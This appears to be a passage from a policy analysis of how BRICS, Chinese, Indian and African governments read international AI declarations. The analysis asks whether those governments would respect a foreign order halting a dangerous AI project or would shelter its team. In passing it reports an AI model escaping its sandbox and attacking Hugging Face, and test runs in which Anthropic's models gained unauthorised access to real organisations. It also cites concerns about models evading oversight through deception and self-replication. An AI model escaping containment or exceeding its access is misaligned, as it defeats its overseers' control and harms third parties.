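| BRICS AI statement, Rio, July 2025 | BRICS members; Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba | No catastrophic wording; "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" | "establish their own regulatory frameworks within their jurisdictions" | "right to benefit from, develop, and use AI" | "avoid barriers to global AI development and supply chains" |
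| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 (Council of the EU draft) | 88 countries and organisations on 21 February; 91 by 24 February | None; "potential security aspects" | "respecting national sovereignty" | "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI" | None on export limits |
| BRICS declaration, New Delhi, September 2026 | BRICS leaders | Recognises AI risks, according to MK | "diversity of national systems and development pathways" | "immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth" | Concern about unilateral tariff and non-tariff measures, according to Hindustan Times |

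### What each side could quote

A host state that wanted to accept the project would find the most support in the Rio statement. The BRICS leaders affirmed that all countries have a right to develop AI, whatever their stage of economic development, and that each may write its own rules. They also called for cooperation to improve access to AI technology and "critical components". A host could present a foreign halt order as another of the barriers these leaders wanted to avoid.

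The leaders also discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. They asked for a prudent approach, but the danger they described was that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" would deepen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence". On that reasoning, a host that took in a defector would be spreading a capability that the issuing state wanted to keep concentrated.

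If the United States had issued the order, it could dismiss the Rio statement, which it never signed. It would find it harder to dismiss the New Delhi summit declaration, which it endorsed and which promises cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty". The Bletchley Declaration describes AI risks in alarming language, but its signatories accepted that a country might classify those risks according to national circumstances. A host could therefore judge a halted model acceptable without contradicting anything it had signed.

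The issuing state would presumably begin by quoting the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It could add that the governments at Bletchley described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature", which weakens any claim that the project is the host's domestic affair. The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the best source for an order based on loss-of-control risk. In it, ministers named deception and "autonomous replication and adaptation" as ways a model might evade human oversight, and acknowledged the need to prevent misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Even the Rio statement would be of some use, since the BRICS leaders promised that humans would keep ultimate authority over AI. If tests showed that the halted model resisted its operators' instructions, a BRICS member that sheltered it would have to explain how it meant to keep that promise.

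Both the host and the state issuing the order could quote the Seoul ministers on jurisdiction. The ministers recognised their role in managing the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models developed there. A host could read this as confirming that AI safety is a national responsibility. But once it accepted the project, a potentially dangerous model would be under development on its territory, and the issuing state could reasonably ask who was evaluating it.

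How much a quotation from these declarations would embarrass a host depends on which ones it signed. China signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul, so its signature commits it to the general warning about catastrophe but not to the more specific passage on evading oversight. Russia signed none of the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris texts. India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates signed the Bletchley, Seoul ministerial and Paris texts and, as BRICS members, joined the Rio statement. A state ordering a halt could quote texts that each of these three had endorsed, though each would have a reply.

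### Whether a signatory must respect a halt order

None of the six texts obliges a signatory to respect another state's halt order. The four summit texts and the Rio statement do not mention such orders, and MK found no restraint on frontier development in the September 2026 declaration. At Bletchley governments resolved to cooperate "as appropriate", and at Seoul ministers mostly affirmed their intentions. EU governments approved the Paris statement as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"), according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The New Delhi summit declaration has the most cautious wording, using "voluntary" ten times in about three pages.

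The Seoul ministers came closest to giving host states a way to check a foreign order to halt an AI project. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. If states had agreed on a threshold, a host's engineers could have tested whether the model exceeded it.

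The Seoul statement refers to some obligations that bind states independently of it. Ministers discussed models that could help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and cited the treaties banning those weapons and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states not to help such groups obtain them. If an issuing state ordered a halt to a project because its model could guide terrorists through making a pathogen, it could argue that these instruments limit what the host may allow. It would still have to connect the model to a prohibited act, and the argument would not support an order based only on loss-of-control risk.

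A host that doubted the claimed danger could also ask for an international body to assess it. Participants in Paris reaffirmed their commitment to start two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. The BRICS leaders promised at Rio to help put both into operation, and insisted that the UN should be central to governing AI. A host that had taken this position could say that it would act on a finding by the panel but not on one government's assertion. That answer would be respectable and consistent with real concern about the danger. But if the training run needed only a few more weeks, the laboratory might finish the model before any international body had met to consider the case.

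### What a signature reveals about belief

A government's signature on one of these texts is evidence of a belief only if governments with that belief sign more often than governments without it. Counting Bletchley as a vote for the danger and Rio as a vote against it could therefore misstate what governments believe. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of governments that feared a catastrophe would sign a text like Bletchley's, and that 80% of those that did not fear one would sign it too. An observer who thought there was a 30% chance that a particular government feared a catastrophe should raise that estimate to about 33% after seeing its signature.

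The figure for the unconcerned governments is as high as 80% because they had plenty of reasons to sign. The text committed them to almost nothing, and a refusal would have attracted attention. A government might also have wanted a seat at later meetings or good relations with the host, or supported the passages on development.

With the same figures, a refusal to sign would change the observer's estimate more than a signature would, lowering it from 30% to about 18%. But this assumes that the government refused because it doubted the danger. Britain, which had organised the summit that produced the word "catastrophic", refused to sign the Paris text and said this was partly because it dealt too weakly with security. An observer who counted signatures without looking at reasons would have recorded Britain as a sceptic.

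A summit's host also has great influence over its subject. Britain convened the Bletchley meeting to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). France's programme included energy, jobs and AI in the public interest, and India organised its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, most of them concerned with access and adoption. India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates signed the ministerial text about models evading human oversight in May 2024, and nine months later signed the Paris text, which does not mention the subject. A simpler explanation than a change of mind by all three, though that is possible, is that they signed what each host proposed. China will hold the BRICS presidency in 2027, so a change of emphasis in the next BRICS declaration may reflect China's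 priorities more than any change of belief in Brazil or the United Arab Emirates.

Officials also settle much of the wording before the leaders arrive. EU governments finished voting to endorse the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. BRICS members work by consensus, so their published statements say roughly as much as every member can accept. The group's foreign ministers were divided over the Iran war when they met in May 2026, and the meeting produced only a statement by the chair, BRICS's *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document* (2026). That document still covered AI. According to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*, the ministers highlighted the economic opportunities and asked for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. Since this language was published despite the dispute,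 probably no member objected to it strongly.

Governments can also agree on a phrase but mean different things by it. A report on BRICS and AI from Fudan University in Shanghai has one section on the members' different perceptions of digital and AI sovereignty and another on the "suppression" of BRICS AI development by some Western countries. One government might take "sovereignty" to mean freedom to buy American models without interference, and another might take it to mean building a complete substitute for them. The first would have much to lose by sheltering a defector from the United States, while the second might see the defector as a faster way to build its substitute.

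A signature from 2023 is also weak evidence about the people who would decide on shelter in late 2026, because governing elites change. Joe Biden's administration signed for the United States at Bletchley and Seoul. Donald Trump's declined to sign in Paris a few weeks after taking office, then endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Britain changed its governing party between Seoul and Paris. Statements that a government drafts alone, such as Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech or what Indian officials tell their own public, have at least not been negotiated with other states.

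Declarations are some evidence of which arguments a government is willing to put its name to, and so which ones it would find awkward to reject later. Officials in Riyadh who dismissed loss of control as science fiction would have to explain why their minister had accepted a statement at Seoul that described it. They could probably do so, since the same statement called for more empirical data on these risks.

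### Whether attention to danger declined

The texts from successive summits seem to show governments losing interest in the dangers of AI. Governments at Bletchley warned of catastrophe, and six months later in Seoul ministers described in some detail how a model might escape oversight. The only AI risk the Paris signatories named was to information integrity, meaning the spread of false or manipulated content. The draft New Delhi declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety". It refers to "security" instead and recommends "industry-led voluntary measures". The names of the meetings shifted similarly, from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit and then the AI Impact Summit.

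Defenders of the later summits can reply that the safety work had moved elsewhere and no longer needed a leaders' meeting. At Seoul, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced agreement on a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks. By then several countries had followed Britain in founding one, according to the UK government. The International AI Safety Report, whose interim version the Seoul ministers had welcomed, was still being published in 2026. The Paris signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety. An institute with engineers is also better evidence of concern than a paragraph in a communiqué, because a government has to pay for it.

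The reply is a good answer to the claim that governments in general stopped caring, but it is less reassuring about the states most likely to doubt a Western halt order. The leaders who supported the institutes at Seoul represented the United States, nine of its allies or partners, and the EU, the same group that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. The wider ministerial group, which included India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, planned to share methods through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", so those countries could take part too. China and Brazil did not sign even that text. As the technical work moved into smaller bodies, the largest gatherings were left to discuss access, investment and skills. An official in a country outside those bodies would have heard less about loss of control from summits in 2026 than in 2023, although AI systems had become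 far more capable.

Days before the BRICS leaders met in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI capability so that safety work could catch up, and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as MK noted. The summit's declaration does not mention restraint. That may show indifference, but diplomats negotiate such texts over months, and India had already held more than four hundred BRICS meetings during its year as chair. Such a late warning would have been difficult to include even if every member had agreed with it.

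MK thought India should have tried anyway, and proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories and agreeing on capability thresholds that could trigger a temporary halt. In the same article, MK warned that a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead. MK therefore wanted India to pair any restraint with wider access to AI, including public-interest computing and systems that work in local languages.

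## How China describes frontier AI risk and foreign calls for restraint

China's government is probably the most important of those that might doubt an American halt order, because Chinese laboratories are close enough to the frontier to use a halted project. Chinese officials say both that AI must stay under human control and that American technology restrictions are a form of containment. The same official often makes both statements, sometimes in a single answer, though foreign commentators tend to treat only one as the real position.

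### Human control and containment together

The most authoritative text is Xi Jinping's speech opening the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI gathering, in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asked governments to prepare laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency systems so that AI is "always under human control". In the next sentence he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, took the remark as a rebuke to the United States for its curbs on sharing technology.

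The two sentences are compatible, because a government can believe both that AI needs strict control and that a rival is using security as an excuse to keep the technology for itself. Such a government could easily imagine a restriction that is a pretext but also stops a real hazard.

Foreign ministry spokespeople vary the balance between security and grievance depending on the question. The day before the speech, Lin Jian was asked about claims that China wanted to use the conference to gain dominance in AI. He replied that all parties should "hold on to the bottom line of security" and that China opposed "technological blockade", according to China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026). When reporters asked in April about American accusations over AI companies' intellectual property, Guo Jiakun expressed only grievance,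 calling the claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In June, Mao Ning said that AI was not the exclusive preserve of major powers, China Daily (2026) reported.

### What Xi may have meant by loss of control

Near the end of the speech, Xi said that governments must constantly refine measures "to forestall loss of control". This was his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists. Xi had raised the risk in January at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, but he was discussing future technologies in general.

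Arcesati is not sure that Xi meant by control what AI safety researchers mean. Chinese policy documents have long called for "controllable" technology, and the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic products. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks is one hint of a technical meaning, since inherent risks might include flaws in a model's design. But in an essay published in the party's leading theoretical journal a day before the speech, human control included preserving people's judgment and power, which is a broader concern than a model resisting being switched off.

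The ambiguity in "control" would affect how Beijing read a halt order. An official who thinks of control as the state's hold over a technology would want to know who was operating the halted model, and might consider it safe once a Chinese agency was in charge. But an American order based on loss-of-control risk would mean that nobody could reliably operate the finished model. Chinese officials could accept the order's wording and still misunderstand the reason for it.

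Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place this time, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of a speech or include it in a brief list. In the same forum, Lu suggests that officials treated the safety of the most general models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and paid more attention as those models approached the frontier. If Lu is right, Chinese officials would have thought least about the dangers of a halted American model that was well ahead of anything in China.

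### The experts and their distance from decisions

Foreign visitors to the Shanghai conference came away with different impressions of how seriously China takes loss of control. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society, an American institution, contains four assessments. Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that regulators care chiefly about information security and politically sensitive content. He expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and thinks cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has better prospects.

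Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Triolo described a growing network of institutes that test advanced models and study how they fail, and thought foreigners should now take it seriously.

Graylin and Triolo drew on different people, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Graylin's contacts included laboratory leaders and people close to the regulators, while Triolo concentrated on the specialists who evaluate models. China has experts on loss of control, and they are becoming better equipped. It is much less clear whether the governing elite would consult them about a halted foreign project and take their advice.

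The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be an obvious place to send such a model because it trains large models itself and runs OpenCompass, a testing system that covers hundreds of benchmarks. But Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to other Chinese developers' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. He credits another body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance under Zeng Yi, with pushing Chinese researchers to study catastrophic and even existential risks. He describes its work as conceptual and scientific, and does not attribute any regulatory power to it.

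Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), at Tsinghua University in Beijing, drew on 14 rounds of unofficial talks that their centre had held with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. Participants in such talks can try out ideas before governments are ready to endorse them, but they cannot commit anyone. The resulting collection on AI in China and the United States, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, was published in June, after Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May to open government talks on AI. In the first paper, Xiao Qian argues that the two countries should not neglect AI safety as a subject for cooperation.

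The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, is much closer to decision-making. He recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Because he runs an intelligence agency, he could as easily have meant espionage and sabotage as models escaping human control.

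### The September 2026 slowdown call

In September 2026 Beijing had to respond in public to an American appeal for restraint. Earlier the same week, on 8 September, the FBI and two other US agencies had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to acquire its abilities. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). According to Castillo and Chan, the ministry dismissed the claims as groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry.

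Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent the time preventing misalignment. He warned that without a slowdown, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He set out a three-part plan. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part, which was to give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems on the same terms as employees.

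In the essay, Amodei also warned of "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else if China took the lead in AI, Castillo and Chan reported. He wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centers outside China, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

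Elon Musk replied that Amodei was right, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that rules and standards were not yet good enough for development to continue as it was, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. President Trump disagreed on Sunday, saying that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

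Many reports of Beijing's response combined a foreign ministry statement with a newspaper editorial. TechRadar wrote that Beijing had labelled the calls "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The ministry did not use the second phrase, which comes from an editorial published that Sunday in the state-run Global Times. The editorial described the essay as full of provisions to contain China. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), published by China's Foreign Ministry, Guo answers a Reuters question in three sentences. He said that AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity, that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. The editorial is a fair guide to the mood in official circles, but a newspaper cannot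 commit the government as a ministry spokesperson can.

"Fear-mongering" is also a loose translation. Wu and Cao (2026), in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, give Guo's Chinese words, which mean roughly "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Reuters had asked about both the proposed slowdown and Amodei's view that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. Chinese officials often complain about talk of a "China threat", as Lin had done in July, so Guo may have been objecting to what Amodei said about China rather than about AI. Xinhua's headline, however, refers to "AI threat narratives", which suggests that its editors thought he meant both, or perhaps only AI.

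Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify, and mentioned that someone could use AI to make biological weapons. Guo's written reply, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026), acknowledged the danger noticeably more readily than his first answer had. He said the speed of AI's development made it all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control". He also pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had published on 14 September, the day of his first answer. It has an updated classification of risks and new recommendations for dealing with them. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he added that no single country or company could find effective solutions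 alone, and that China supported the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

### Whether Beijing rejected the danger, the messenger or the terms

Guo's second answer suggests that Beijing did not dismiss the danger outright. Chinese officials also had evidence besides Amodei's word. Triolo writes that participants at the Shanghai conference discussed an incident in which OpenAI's GPT 6.0 model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Asia Society assessments, adds that defenders turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after an American model refused to help.

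Chinese officials had reason to distrust Anthropic. Its paper *2028*, published in May on the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing, argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. Fudan University listed the paper beside a White House memorandum on distillation and a congressional bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, all from around the time of the summit. A Chinese official who opened Amodei's essay in September would probably have known him as an advocate of beating China. Stan reports that Xiao Qian, who had urged cooperation on AI safety in June, told the Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiao evidently took AI safety seriously while doubting Anthropic.

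The terms were a bigger obstacle, and would have been no matter who proposed them. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power. In July, several of Graylin's contacts had similarly argued that if the United States cared about safety, it would supply more chips, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing.

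Extra chips could allow more testing, but a laboratory could also use them to train a more capable model sooner, so an American official who sincerely feared loss of control would have good reason to refuse. The contacts' test would therefore classify some sincere governments as protectionist. It does show that these Chinese specialists would accept access to computing power, or the removal of Chinese companies from American sanctions lists, as proof of good faith. Graylin heard the request for removal more often than any other.

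Guo called for safeguards, laws and international cooperation, but he did not say in either answer that anyone should slow down. A government can agree that AI might escape control and still believe that better regulation will prevent this without a pause. This is awkward for a state that wants Beijing to respect a halt order, because a halt is the measure that Chinese officials declined to endorse.

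The September episode concerned a company's appeal, so it is only partial evidence of how Beijing would treat a state's order. Amodei had no authority to stop anyone else's work, and the president, who had some, had just rejected the idea. Guo was responding to a private citizen's plan, much of which would have required sacrifices from China. An order to halt an American laboratory would require a sacrifice from the United States and, at first, nothing from China, so Beijing ought to find it easier to believe.

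Chinese officials might still distrust an American halt order. Because of Trump's remark about winning, they would wonder whether a later halt for safety reasons meant he had learned something alarming or had found another way to win. They might also doubt that the project had really stopped. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, told the Global Times that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation. On that view, a halt order could look like the American state taking over a valuable project while pretending to close it, and sheltering the researchers could look like denying a rival what it wanted.

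### China's own export controls

A month later, on 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry made a security argument of its own when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and large computing clusters. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

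Xi had warned in July against stretching national security too far in AI. Chinese officials can reply that their list is narrow and that the United States started the practice. Still, the draft makes it harder for them to claim that every security restriction on AI is a pretext. If Washington halted a project to stop dangerous technology from spreading, it could cite the draft as a precedent, and Beijing would have to argue about the facts of the case.

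The draft's scope offers some evidence of its motive but does not settle it. The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Someone could misuse a model through an interface, which suggests that the drafters worried more about losing know-how than about what foreigners might do with the model. But a company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor users and cut them off, so the same distinction could also help prevent misuse. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Such releases are nearly impossible to recall, so the exemption could fit either motive.

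Foreign observers had been unsure of Beijing's motive since the summer, when the press first reported that it was considering limits on its best models. Arcesati could not tell whether officials feared misaligned models or technology leaks. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressured them to stop publishing their models. Graylin concluded that the leaders had not yet been informed, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned limits were narrow. If Chinese specialists and foreign experts cannot easily identify the motive for a restriction in Beijing, Chinese officials would presumably have the same trouble with one in Washington.

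The controls could also make China an issuing state, facing the same problem as the United States of teams trying to continue halted projects abroad. A Chinese team that wanted to continue its project in Singapore or Abu Dhabi could not lawfully take a restricted model without permission, and the Manus case suggests that Beijing would pursue people as well as technology. Chinese officials therefore have some interest in states generally respecting such orders, and they might weigh that interest before taking in an American defector, especially if they expected to issue orders of their own.

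### The November talks in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, two months after a summit at which the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their governments described the conversation differently. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

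Xi had already used the Chinese phrase in Shanghai in July, so on this point Beijing had published only what it had already said on its own. Trump's phrase implies limits that bind both countries, but the Chinese account, as Thorbecke reports it, does not go that far. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding.

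An American halt order could still cite what Xi said in Shenzhen. If tests showed that a model evaded its operators, Washington could argue that sheltering it would contradict China's commitment to human control. Beijing could answer that it would keep the model under human control on Chinese territory, and that nobody had agreed to let one country decide when control was lost.

### Two explanations of Chinese caution

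One explanation is that Chinese leaders increasingly fear extreme risks. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes this hopeful view, citing evidence that ranges from China's national AI plan of 2017 to Xi's speech in Shanghai. MIRI is an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Supporters of this view can also point to the new safety framework, the testing institutes and Guo's second answer, which included, unprompted, the phrase about AI getting out of control. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects the government to follow up with more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers may publish.

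The other explanation is that safety language helps China abroad and the party at home. In his speech, Xi also promoted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan but no major Western democracy, and *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) presents it as an answer to the call of developing countries. A government that wants to lead such a group has to sound responsible. Lu observes that Chinese companies now sell their models in markets where people worry about safety, and leaves open whether the change in Beijing is strategic or opportunistic. Graylin's contacts near the regulators told him that, within China, "safety" in practice means security and control of information.

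Most of the evidence fits both explanations. Leaders would order more testing before release whether they feared runaway AI or wanted to censor AI output. A burdensome measure that served neither censorship nor diplomacy, such as delaying a popular Chinese model because it had resisted instructions in a test, would distinguish the two. No such case is public yet, and Lu notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on its most general models. Official language has changed since January, but that is weak evidence that beliefs have changed.

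If Chinese leaders fear extreme risks, they would probably still question Washington's motives in public, while privately asking for the test results and having the Shanghai laboratory look for similar behaviour in Chinese models. They would learn little from the order itself. With the earlier illustrative figures, a government whose trust in the issuing state was only 0.1 would raise its estimate of the danger from 5% to about 6%, or from 20% to about 23%, so its decision would depend almost entirely on what it already believed. If it thought that halting a leading American company was so expensive that insincere governments would do it in only 5% of cases, its estimate would rise from 5% to about 11%, or from 20% to about 36%.

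If Beijing uses safety language mainly to serve other goals, it would treat the order as part of its rivalry with the United States. Officials could call the order proof of American hegemony or of American recklessness, depending on which was more useful at the time, and would judge the project by what it could add to Chinese capability. They might still not welcome it, because a government preoccupied with domestic control would be wary of a foreign team with an unfinished model whose behaviour is uncertain and which was trained without regard to Chinese content rules. They would be more likely to want the researchers and their methods, under Chinese supervision, than to let the laboratory carry on as before.

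Under both explanations, the foreign ministry's first statement would be hostile, so Washington would learn little from it. In September it took a follow-up question and one more day for the ministry to say anything about preventing loss of control. Washington would learn more if Beijing asked for the technical evidence behind a halt order, particularly through a private channel, where it would have no audience to impress.

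## How India and other states without leading laboratories see the risk

Unlike Chinese officials, officials in India, Kenya or Costa Rica cannot expect their own laboratories to build systems close to the best American ones. When they speak in public about the risks of AI, they often mean the risk of exclusion. Their countries could lose access to the best models, come to depend on a few foreign suppliers, or have to follow rules that other governments wrote.

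Suppose that a country's hospitals and software firms rely on models from a laboratory that a foreign government has just ordered to stop. They would not get the next model, and their own government would have had no part in the decision. An official who sees exclusion as the main danger could count the order itself as a harm before anyone has examined the halted model. The US restrictions on foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that Washington was willing to limit what customers abroad could use.

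Officials can hold this view without thinking that AI is harmless. They can already see exclusion happening, whereas experts disagree about whether anyone will lose control of an AI system. One objection is that a catastrophe would also reach countries with no laboratories, making access to AI worth little. How much this matters to officials depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is, which is rarely clear from public statements about access.

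### What officials have said

Abhishek Singh, a senior figure in the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, spoke in New Delhi in February 2026 at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research institutions from Asia, Africa and Latin America. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Singh said that nobody disagrees with the aim of safe and trusted AI, and he mentioned the risks of frontier models without disputing them. But he complained that identifying risks is not enough if countries lack the tools to test for them. He noted that developers evaluate most models mainly in English, while India has 22 official languages. He asked how more countries could get access to the tools and studies of bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

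Singh's concern about safety was thus partly about access. If Indian officials could not test a halted model themselves, they would have to rely on what the issuing state or the laboratory told them.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, objected at the same event that countries in the global south had no real place in discussions of safety. He said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies", which would exclude most of Europe too. He wanted safety to cover environmental damage, bias and misinformation, and described governance as a question of power.

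Similar complaints came up in Geneva in July 2026, at the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports that a Pakistani delegate said a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and that a South African speaker demanded frameworks suited to developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few countries hold most AI infrastructure, they also hold most of the evidence about its risks. This makes it hard for a government to judge a halt order, because the states most likely to issue one also hold most of the evidence.

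Brazil, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates took a similar position when they joined the BRICS statement at Rio. Indonesia and the Emirates had accepted the Seoul passage on models that evade human oversight, so their support for the Rio statement does not show that they dismiss the danger.

Amitabh Kant, who once represented India in G20 negotiations, argues that the country does not need to build the world's biggest AI models. He sees its best opportunity in combining AI with green energy and sustainable cities, according to Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*. A government that shared his view would want to keep using good models but might have little interest in sheltering a team trying to build a better one.

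### African speeches and strategies

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African states and the African Union, along with AI strategies from thirteen states and the Union. They coded each document by hand for its tone and its attention to development and to safety.

All fourteen strategies strongly emphasize development. Nigeria links AI to its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a continental hub. Their emphasis on safety varies much more. Iluobe and Selvan rated it high for Nigeria and Morocco, but low for Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania.

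Leaders' statements do not always match their country's AI strategy. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' statements scored low, and Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." The statements are arguably the better guide to how a country would respond to a halt order, because its leaders would help make that decision.

Where these governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems, and little about concentrated power or dependence on foreign technology, although Kenya's strategy does discuss "data colonialism" and the power of platforms. So exclusion is not the main theme of African policy documents either. Governments seem to complain about being excluded from rule-making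 mainly when they meet the countries that write the rules, and to talk about growth when they address their own citizens.

The study covers governments' public statements, and its sample leaves out some material because of language barriers. A prime minister who never mentions loss of control in speeches may consider it fanciful, or may think voters want to hear about electricity and jobs.

### Indian reactions to the slowdown call

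Indian commentators reacted in several ways to Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown. Some accepted the danger and wanted India to act on it. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a column named after the Indian principle of non-violence, argued that India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to use the moment to shape AI safety to India's benefit and set an example for other emerging economies. It presented safety as a way for India to gain influence, which is nearly the reverse of the complaint that other countries use safety to keep India out.

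MK was sceptical of predictions of human extinction and thought no government should base policy on one researcher's worst case. But MK thought it wrong to wait for the worst case while smaller failures were already occurring. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. MK wanted India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a limited agreement to pace development, with outside inspection and a fixed review date.

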